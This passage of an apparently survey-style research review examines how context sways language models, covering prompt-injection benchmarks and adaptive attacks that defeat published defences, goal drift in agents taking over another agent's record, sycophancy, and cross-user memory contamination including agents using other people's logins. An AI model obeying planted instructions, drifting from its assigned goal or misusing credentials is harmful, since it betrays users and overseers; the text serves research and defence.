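Here N is the number of examples and b is the log-odds before any of them, which is negative for a persona that training discourages. The constant γ sets how strongly the examples count, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples add less than earlier ones. The probability of answering as the persona is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

To see what this predicts, take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. The evidence term is then the square root of N:

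| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The behaviour changes abruptly even though the evidence builds up gradually. The first four examples make almost no difference, while going from 16 to 64 raises the probability of the persona by 76 percentage points. The crossover, where the two ways of answering are equally likely, comes at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which here is 6², or 36. Safety testers who stopped at 16 examples would see the persona in about one answer in eight and could easily miss how close the model was to switching.

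The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered yes-or-no questions as one of five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state. In their account, steering adds a constant to the log-odds and so raises or lowers the number of examples at which the crossover occurs.

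The fit was very close, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities on data left out of the fitting, and 0.97 between predicted and observed crossover points. But the left-out data came from other steering strengths on the same personas, and the researchers had already fitted the constants for each persona. The results support the shape of the curve, but they don't show that the equation can predict the crossover for a new persona or model in advance. The equation also describes average behaviour in a choice between two options when every example points the same way, which seldom happens in real conversations.

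### Planted instructions and attack success rate

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to take an action rather than express an opinion. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking accounts. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker who controls some of the text the agent will read wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

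Pairing all 16 banking tasks with all nine attacker goals gives 144 tests. The original benchmark had 629 tests in total. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, because the office suite has grown from 240 tests to 560. Ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether the money moved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted instruction might mislead it too.

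The benchmark reports three main rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of tests in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of tests in which it does what the attacker wanted.

The utility figures are needed because an agent that refused to read any email would be safe from instructions hidden in email but useless as an assistant. Definitions of utility vary, and *SecOPD* counts the user's task as completed even when the attack also succeeds, so one run can count toward both the utility and attack success rates.

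An attack and the user's task often both succeed. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a report sent to a supervisor and an attacker who wants a copy. The agent can do both, and the supervisor would notice nothing wrong. *SkillHarm* (2026) tests attacks hidden in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. The user's task also succeeded in 48.1% of successful attacks of one type and 37.9% of another.

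The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. *AgentHijack* (2026) used altered image patches to attack agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The agent's output contained the attacker's target text in 84.5% of 600 cases, but the software accepted the output as a valid action in only 47.0%, and the action took effect in 20.3%. One agent produced the target text every time but never carried out the attack.

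A score of zero does not prove resistance either. In the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act, to distinguish hesitation from resistance.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

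A fixed test uses the same planted texts against every agent, so results are easy to compare. But a defence can score well by recognising the typical wording of those texts, whereas a real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's safety training. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

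*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. A separate model writes a planted text and revises it over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. A defence may also score well against fixed attacks that would have failed without it. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time.

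Some adapted attacks did worse than the fixed ones because the researchers required each new text to differ from the texts they started with. A real attacker would keep whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is more relevant.

The attack success rate also depends on what the user asks for. The fixed attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. An extra item on a to-do list looks like part of the task, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands may miss it. A benchmark's average attack success rate therefore depends partly on how many open-ended tasks it contains.

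In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with planted instructions, most of which they had collected from real websites. They tried each of 1,024 tasks against seven browsing agents. If the original text failed, a model revised it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The original texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the revised ones on 30.66% to 95.41%.

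Those two ranges compare a single attempt with as many as 64, so some of the increase could come from persistence alone. If an unchanged text works with probability p on every task, 64 independent tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^64. This is an upper limit for a given average p, because in reality some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeating a text on those gains little. The third column below applies the formula to the measured rates:

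| Agent | Original text, one attempt | Upper limit for 64 repeats | Adapted text, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

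For GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the adapted attacks succeeded far more often than repetition alone could explain, so the rewriting clearly helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, repetition could in principle explain the whole increase. These limits on what repetition could achieve are rough, since 0.49% of 1,024 tasks is only five successes. In either case, the single-attempt figures greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

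The adapted attacks also succeeded more often at changing an agent's answers than its actions. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker wanted a different answer and 7.90% of tasks that required a change in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

Human attackers adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Participants tried to trigger a harmful action while leaving no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the shares of tasks in the table. A model that stops 99.5% of attempts may still fail on many tasks if attackers can try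 each one hundreds of times.

Adapting an attack requires a way to test it on the target or on something similar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that texts tuned on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5. When the search could query GPT-5 itself, it succeeded within four attempts in 30% of cases.

### Movement away from the target

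Most of these scores count any failure to reach the target as resistance. In the persuader and listener experiment, a listener that switches from the right answer to a wrong one other than the persuader's target counts as having resisted. The context-following rate excludes inconsistent answers, although a false claim may have caused the inconsistency.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured the two parts of a shift separately. Eight models rated moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then read an argument for a different rating. When that rating was four or more points from a model's own, the model gave it almost no probability, but still became less confident in its original answer. Its average rating also moved 7% to 24% of the way towards the one argued for. A score that counted only exact agreement would miss nearly all of this. The distance-based version of Nguyen and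 colleagues' targeted persuasion score would detect the movement towards the target.

A cue can also backfire, making a model less likely to choose the option the cue favours. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between two options with no cue, with a cue favouring the first, and with a matching cue favouring the second. In life-and-death choices between groups of people, 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue, compared with 10.5% on a test of social stereotypes and 0.2% on everyday dilemmas. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, about three-quarters of the significant effects on the first two tests went against the cue. When the researchers asked about a sample of the backfires afterwards, the models usually identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice.

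Security tests can also record partial effects. *Not an A11y* (2026), which covers agents that operate Android phones, distinguishes a completed attack from two partial effects. In "context drift", the agent adopts the planted instruction in its reasoning or plan. In the other, it takes an unauthorised first step towards the attacker's goal. An agent gets credit for a clean rejection only if it keeps to the user's aim and takes no such step. But these labels still describe movement towards the attacker's goal.

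Researchers need to compare the agent's behaviour with and without the planted text to detect changes in any direction. Chen and colleagues make this possible by providing a clean copy of every attacked page. Suppose an agent is choosing between three suppliers, and one supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to recommend that company. The agent would have recommended the company after reading the clean page. Instead, it ignores the instruction, decides that the company is untrustworthy and recommends another. The attack success rate is zero and the user still gets a recommendation, so the test records no harm, even though the planted text changed the agent's choice.

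## Measuring incidental influence within one session

When nobody has supplied a text to steer the model, there is no target answer from which to calculate a success rate, so researchers have to compare the model's answers to the same item in two contexts. One is a fresh context with only the standing instructions and the item. The other also includes routine history, such as earlier questions and answers. Researchers must repeat both versions to account for chance.

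Some models' answers vary by chance more than others'. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) asked small open models for the same judgment three times under identical conditions. Qwen3-8B chose the same category all three times in 97.9% of cases, while Llama3.1-8B did so in only 48.6%. A simple count of changed answers would make Llama3.1-8B look easily influenced even if the added context had no effect.

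Subtracting the changes that occur by chance doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p₀ in a fresh context and p₁ after the history. One answer of each kind will differ with probability

p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

If p₀ is 0.5, the expected share of changed answers is 0.5 whatever p₁ is, so a rise from 50% to 90% would not change it. Estimating the two probabilities separately and comparing them is better, but it takes many answers. With ten answers per condition and probabilities near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points for a single item. Averaging over 60 such items reduces it to about 3 points.

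Free text adds another difficulty because a second model usually has to judge whether two answers differ. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses GPT-5 to compare answers given with and without parts of a conversation's history. The researchers worried that the history might distract the judge too, so they added a version that gave the judge only the user's earlier turns from that history.

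### Earlier verdicts in one conversation

Companies use models to review code, moderate comments and mark exams, often running many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used 12 models and 84,088 calls to test whether earlier verdicts affect later ones. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items: whether some code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Some questions followed a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers, in which the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The design called for ten answers per item in a fresh context and ten after each kind of history.

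The measure is a bias score:

bias score = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | fresh context)

The target is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two kinds. The average score was −0.054. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the scores gives an effect size of d = −0.17. Temkit describes this as a shift of about five percentage points towards "no", and says that history pulls a model towards its prevailing answer. Under the formula, however, a negative score means that the model moved away from the target. The averages for each kind of history make the direction clearer:

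| Earlier answers | Target | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made "yes" more common, and a mostly-"no" history did so most. Two other results in the study are consistent with this. In a separate test on the code items, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of opening with "yes" rose from a baseline of 0.13 after either one-sided history. The same model rejected five borderline forum comments ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but accepted them ten times out of ten after ten mostly negative turns.

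The five-point figure also understates the change, because positive and negative scores partly cancel in the average. Across the three kinds of history, "yes" rose by about 9 points. Most of that rise did not depend on which answer was in the majority. The two one-sided histories share a rise of 8.3 points, and the remainder is a movement of 3 points away from the majority. On the same items, the average shift was 1.52 times as large after negative history as after positive history, but by the formula's own measure, negative history made the models more approving.

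Having judged other items seems to matter more than what the verdicts were. For two models and the code items, Temkit replaced 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The score went from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B. Quiz questions are shorter than code samples, so length may explain some of this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a similar result, with most of the safety judges it tested performing about as well when the prompt included irrelevant information. It measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

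Answers shifted more on items where the model was already unsure. The average score was −0.041 (d = −0.15) on items where all of the model's fresh answers agreed, and −0.135 (d = −0.36) on items where they split roughly seven to three or closer. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the size of the shift, regardless of direction. Chance would produce some of that correlation, since divided answers vary more from one batch of ten to the next.

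Answers with no clear yes or no add further uncertainty. They made up 7.09% of the total and over a fifth of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 30B. Temkit left them out, but calculated that d would range from −0.025 if all of them had counted against the effect to −0.32 if all had counted in its favour. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide for an effect this small.

For verdicts with serious consequences, Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item. This takes more computation because the system can't reuse text it has already processed, but it removes all the history unless a memory feature brings it back.

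The evidence is much weaker for the cheaper remedy, which is to mix items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no". When three models judged 21 items in a single conversation, the average score was further from zero in mixed order (−0.116) than in sorted order (−0.015). Temkit recommends mixing because the share of "no" answers climbed steadily through the sorted conversations. But those conversations put the good items first and the bad ones last, so the share would have climbed even if every answer had been correct.

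### Taking over another agent's record

An agent may also continue work that a different agent began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues studied this in a simulated investment fund in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, and emails from stakeholders pressed it to care about the environment instead. The drift score runs from 0 to 1, and when the whole budget is invested it equals the share held in the wrong stocks.

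All the newer models kept to the goal when they ran on their own for 30 steps, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of one GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further after taking over. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

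The inherited record is an incidental influence, because GPT-4o-mini didn't write it to steer a successor. The emails are a deliberate influence, and they appear both in the record and in the ten steps that follow. The same emails didn't influence the newer models when they started without the record, so the record clearly made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show what effect the record would have had without the emails.

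A second experiment comes closer to that. The system prompt itself told the agent to minimise emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then return to pursuing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran that phase and ten more steps before handing over to the model being tested. After the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. However, the paper presents pressure messages as a standard part of the simulation, so these runs may have included them too.

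In a third experiment, each model worked through both phases itself, and partway through the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This experiment too included deliberate pressure, always against the current goal, so after the switch the pressure favoured profit.

The drift score has a weakness when one agent takes over from another. The successor inherits a portfolio as well as a record, and the wrong stocks count against it until it sells them. In the 32-step experiment, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to use its total budget, but the models could equally have been reluctant to undo earlier trades. To separate the two explanations, researchers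 could hand over the same portfolio without the record.

The effect was also weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure from messages and patient deaths to rank by medical need. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under that pressure, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. Sorting a queue leaves less room for interpretation than managing a fund, and each new ranking can completely correct the last one.

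### Long negative narratives

People tell companion and counselling chatbots about bullying, betrayal and loneliness. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, tested whether such material changes a model's moral judgment. They collected 100 narratives adapted from real murder cases and 200 about everyday deception, violence, invasions of privacy or harm to vulnerable people. Ten models answered the Moral Scenarios questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, with and without narratives in the context. After the murder narratives, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.2% and Mistral-7B's from 52.7% to 38.7%. Nemotron-49B's accuracy hardly changed.

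These drops show that the added text affected the answers, but not that its bleak content was responsible. The main comparison has no neutral text of the same length, and even true, related statements lowered accuracy in the entrainment experiments described earlier. Yu and colleagues also interpret the results unevenly, treating falls in accuracy as moral degradation but attributing rises to unstable decisions that happened to be correct.

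The comparisons between narratives are more informative. First-person stories lowered accuracy more than third-person versions with the same meaning, and stories about mistreating vulnerable people lowered it the most on questions about vulnerable people. Extra length can't easily explain either result, so at least part of the effect seems to come from the stories' content and wording.

The evidence about real use consists of selected pairs of answers. In one pair, a counselling chatbot first advises a bullied student to talk to someone they trust. After being given stories of abandonment, it tells the student to stop hoping for help. A few examples can't show how often such answers occur. In the study's threat model, an attacker deliberately feeds stories to a public chatbot, but a distressed user who told the same stories would have the same effect incidentally.

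### Why some effects level off and others grow

Temkit found no overall growth in bias between 5 and 50 turns, with a correlation below 0.01 between the number of turns and the bias score. Temkit tested no histories shorter than five turns, so the results can't show whether bias grew before that point. Token probabilities also gave a less clear result for Llama 3.2 3B, whose probability of "yes" rose by a further 4 points after mostly-"no" histories and 13 points after mostly-"yes" ones.

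In another experiment, Temkit placed five mostly-"no" turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn history that was otherwise evenly split. The scores were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively. Temkit concludes that five biased turns anywhere are enough, but those turns may have added nothing, since the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 (an average of −0.375) on the same code items after 50 evenly split turns.

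In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also report that drift levels off, in conversations of up to about ten turns. At each turn they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level. Reminding the model of its goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

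This is a comparison with another model, not with a fresh context. If a long conversation made both models chattier to the same degree, the divergence wouldn't change. The estimate of the stable level comes from a regression of each turn's change on the current divergence:

change = a + b × divergence, which gives a stable level of −a/b

Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a force that pulls the model back. Measurement noise also makes b negative, because a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. One of their two tasks also involves deliberate influence, because the user keeps asking for a more conversational style after the instructions required a formal one.

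Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents copy their own earlier responses, and copy them more as the context gets longer, even when the situation is identical. Deliberate pressure can also build up. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. In the fund simulation, most models drifted more after 32 steps than after 16. In tests by Geng and colleagues on two conservative texts, longer book excerpts generally shifted answers more.

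Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the extra length contains. Temkit's longer histories keep the same proportions of "yes" and "no", so they add repetition without making the pattern more one-sided. A longer book excerpt adds new arguments, and an adversary can choose each message in response to the last. In the fund, a longer first phase gives the previous agent more time to build up holdings that its successor must sell. The finding of Wan and colleagues is the clearest evidence here that length itself can matter, because it comes from identical situations, which rule out this difference in holdings.

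*DelusionEval* (2026) describes a way to separate the effects of length and content in real conversations. The method varies how many earlier messages a chatbot receives, then fits a statistical model that includes both that number and how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour being measured. If length no longer has an effect once the model accounts for those earlier instances, the chatbot is probably repeating its own earlier behaviour.

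### When a shift is an error

Context is supposed to change answers. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares answers to a user's last message alone with answers to the whole conversation. An estimated 44.7% differed materially. The answers with full context scored higher on average (3.80 against 3.31 on a satisfaction scale from 0 to 4) and did worse in only 6.0% of cases. Starting with a fresh context would have removed useful information along with any unwanted influence. Fresh contexts suit separate code reviews because each piece of code can be judged on its own, which is rarely true of the last message in a conversation.

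A shift is warranted if the evidence in the context supports it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge this by the support available when the model answers, regardless of whether the suggested answer is correct. Following a reliable source can therefore be warranted even when the source is wrong. In their tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source suggested the answer, the rates were 27% and 98%. A test that treated every shift as a failure would rank Opus 5 far ahead, even though Opus 5 also ignored most of the well-supported suggestions.

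When the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the shift. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be A or B, and a user says it is B. If the user is right 80% of the time, the probability of B should rise from 50% to 80%. If the user is right only half the time, it should stay at 50%. A model that moves to 65% in both cases gets the same shift score in each, even though it moved 15 points too little in the first case and 15 points too much in the second.

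*Resist and Update* (2026) uses artificial problems with known probabilities, in which the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence in one version and only as pressure in another. For questions without known probabilities, *BASIL* (2025) uses the model's own estimates of the starting belief and the strength of the evidence. This tests whether the model is self-consistent, but its estimates could be wrong.

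### Separating revision from drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) is a benchmark meant to distinguish belief revision based on evidence from drift without it. It has 2,400 scripted histories of 10 to 50 sessions, in which a user's views on health, politics, personal values or products sometimes change. After each session, the model under test estimates the user's current beliefs on scales from −1 to +1. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model tracks the user's beliefs, which it could do perfectly while its own answers drifted. The researchers use "drift" to mean the model nudging the user's beliefs, but the model under test can't have done this because the dialogues already exist.

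One of their measures, the Drift Coherence Score, should be near 1 when a model resists drift. It is

1 − average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual belief

In the sessions the score covers, the user receives no new evidence, so their belief should stay about the same. If it doesn't change at all, the similarity is zero and the score is 1 whatever the model does, even if its estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 for no reason. The score falls only if the user's belief did change and the estimate moved in the same direction, so it penalises accurate tracking.

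This casts doubt on the study's main finding, a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. The formulas alone would tend to give a model that tracks users closely a higher score for following changes than for resisting drift, as with GPT-4o.

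The Evidence Sensitivity Index is more useful. It is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's estimate changes noticeably, minus the share of drift sessions in which it does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at +0.63. But the user's views also change in the evidence sessions, so a model could score well by copying the user's latest view without weighing the evidence.

Guo and Cui separate the two influences more successfully by varying them independently around one proposition, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics. Each scenario has four versions, which contain relevant evidence, pressure from someone who wants a particular conclusion, both, or neither. The evidence and the pressure favour the same conclusion, and the controls keep the wording similar. When Qwen3-8B chose between supporting, opposing and being uncertain, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure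 0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1. When it recommended an action instead, the effects were −0.04 and 0.18. Which influence appears stronger therefore depends on the response format.

The choice of control matters just as much. In a separate check on the first format, pressure had an effect of 0.08 compared with a message that only mentioned the stakeholder, and −0.13 compared with one in which the stakeholder encouraged careful attention to evidence.

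The same four-way design would work for measuring incidental influence, with routine history in place of pressure. A model could review a piece of code with or without a failed test result, and with or without ten earlier reviews of unrelated code. The earlier reviews should not affect the verdict, and the test result should change it by the same amount whether or not they are present.

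## Incidental influence carried over by memory and shared state

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier turns from a model's context, but a memory feature can bring some of their content back. The software either stores an exchange word for word or has a model condense it into short notes, a step called consolidation. It then typically retrieves entries by their similarity to the new request, as a RAG system does. A remark can therefore affect an answer given weeks later, or one given to someone else if several users share the store.

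Many statements are true only for a certain person, purpose or period, and a memory entry can lose those conditions. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested memory products with casual, hedged remarks, such as that someone was reportedly an administrator. Two products that consolidate memories turned this remark into a confident, dated statement that the person was an administrator, for all five wordings tried. Each of the four models then tested in the rewriting role dropped the hedge for at least four of the five wordings. Entries also go out of date. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with an old memory, found that a model may recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update.

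### One user's definition of "last year"

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what they call unintentional cross-user contamination, in which material that was right for one user harms the answer another user gets.

In their leading example, user A asks an agent to count last year's patients. The agent takes "last year" to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2. The counts could differ this way if, for example, it is June and both patients arrived this March. The agent stores its exchange with B. When user C asks the question in A's words, the agent applies B's definition and answers 2, although the correct answer for C is 0. C cannot tell from the reply which definition the agent used.

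B did mean to steer the model, but only on B's own question, so the influence on C's answer is incidental. Yang and colleagues describe the path with a write operation W, a read operation R and the agent f:

new store = W(old store, user, request, answer, actions)

retrieved text = R(store, later user, later request)

later answer and actions = f(later user, later request, retrieved text)

Both R and f have access to the later user's identity, so a system could in principle withhold B's definition from C. But one of the two agents in the study retrieves entries by similarity of meaning, and C's question is nearly identical to B's.

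To measure contamination, the researchers ran each later task twice, once from the store as it was before the earlier exchange and once from the store with that exchange added. They kept only later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it. They wrote 34 conventions for the earlier users, of three types:

- **Semantic** contamination changes what the agent takes a request to mean. One user wants microbiology cultures counted as lab tests, and a later user who asks for the five most frequent lab tests gets a list that includes them.
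- **Transformation** contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wants hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needs a number is told "nonzero".
- **Procedural** contamination changes the method. One user wants each procedure counted once per patient, and a later user who wants the total number of procedures gets a ranking based on patients.

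The tests used two agents, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records, and its memory holds earlier questions, background knowledge and solution code. It queried two clinical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent, from the MURMUR framework, works in a simulated Slack workspace with everyone's full conversation history in its context. Contamination occurred in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack.

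These percentages measure two different things. For the clinical databases, the researchers compared the agent's answers with the correct ones, so a run counted as contaminated even if the agent gave no answer. The agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures on MIMIC-III but only 2% on eICU, where nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers. For Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the earlier user's convention.

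Some of that behaviour may not have been a mistake. One Slack convention, which begins "In our workspace", reserves the #general channel for official announcements. A later user asks the agent to find the channel with the most members and post a survey there. If the agent posts to #random instead, the study counts this as contamination. But if the rule applies to the whole workspace, a helpful colleague might have done the same, or at least mentioned the rule.

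The samples are also small. On MIMIC-III, 59 of 99 runs were contaminated, and those runs came from 11 conventions with three later tasks each and three trials per task. The trials ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in picking tokens, so the three runs of a task are nearly repeats.

### From exposure to effect

Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors if they transferred, and made transfer likely. EHRAgent retrieved four memory entries for each request, and its memory held only five after the earlier exchange added one. The new entry would be left out only if it was the least similar of the five to the later question, and the researchers had written it to resemble that question. The rates therefore measure how often an agent misapplies a convention that is almost certain to be in its context. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would also require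 knowing how often users leave such conventions behind and how often later requests retrieve them. If one request in 100 retrieved a convention that didn't apply, a misapplication rate of 60% would mean six contaminated answers per 1,000 requests.

Liu and colleagues (2026) measured retrieval and misuse separately in *Whose Credential Is It?*. They put 763 past logins from 99 simulated users into one store, then had agents carry out tasks for individual users. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five retrieved notes included another user's login. An agent running on a DeepSeek model used another person's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

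When the researchers removed the user's own login for an app and presented someone else's as the user's record, all seven agents used that login in 80% to 94% of runs. Agents misused logins in 92 of 305 runs when notes left out the owners' names, but in only one run when otherwise identical notes included them.

The low rates under ordinary retrieval may not apply to conventions such as B's, because an agent can't check a definition of "last year" the way it can check a login. It can compare a username with the name of the person it is serving, and in this simulation it could always look up the right password.

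### Cleaning entries before storage

Yang and colleagues also tested a way to keep contamination out of the store. A model rewrites each exchange before it is stored, keeping the core request, the facts and the steps of the solution. It removes personal preferences, formatting and counting rules, local definitions and one user's way of working. If it can't separate the two kinds of content safely, it stores nothing. For B's exchange, it should keep the question about last year's patients and delete "past 12 months".

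Each cell gives the contamination rate in percent before and after cleaning:

| Dataset | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |

Cleaning worked best on Slack because the shared state there consists only of messages. Once the cleaner deletes the sentence that states a convention, the convention is gone from the context. EHRAgent's entries also contain code, which the cleaner left largely unchanged. If B's code selects patients from the past 12 months, it still does so after the cleaner removes that phrase from B's question. The entry then looks like a general solution to C's question, and the agent copies it.

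Some conventions, such as a rounding function or a date condition, appear in one place in the code, so a program could in principle find and remove them. A procedural convention may shape the whole solution, including which tables the code joins and the order in which it adds up values. No single line contains it, which may be why cleaning reduced procedural contamination so little on both clinical databases.

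Stored code can also preserve an ordinary mistake. In one exchange, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate between the first and last measurements, regardless of direction. The agent's code subtracted the lowest of all the values from the highest, which would usually be wrong even for that request. The cleaner removed the user's request for an absolute value but left the code. A later user who asked for the change got 26 when the right answer was −1.

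The cleaning results are probably optimistic. The cleaner's instructions list rounding, month-only dates, counting unique items and "zero/nonzero binning" as things to remove, along with typical openings such as "for billing" and "for dashboard". The test conventions closely follow these patterns, so an unfamiliar kind of convention might get through more often. The study also measured only contamination, on which a cleaner that stored nothing would score zero, so the results don't show how much useful material the store lost.

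### Everyday conversations with a personal agent

A user's own history can cause the same problem. For example, someone in a hurry might tell an assistant to send a message without checking first, and the assistant might record this as a standing preference. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its long-term state in text files. These hold memories, instructions, rules for using tools and a profile of the user.

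The researchers generated conversations of 24 turns about everyday assistance, in English and Chinese. Each also had four versions with one planted item, such as a compromised tool message or a note from a web page, which made 350 conversations in all. After each conversation, they scored the changes to the agent's files for three dangers: weaker requirements for permission, broader use of tools, and more action without checks. Each danger gets a severity from 0 to 3, and each file a weight from 1 to 3 according to its importance:

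file score = weight × (permission + tools + autonomy) / 3

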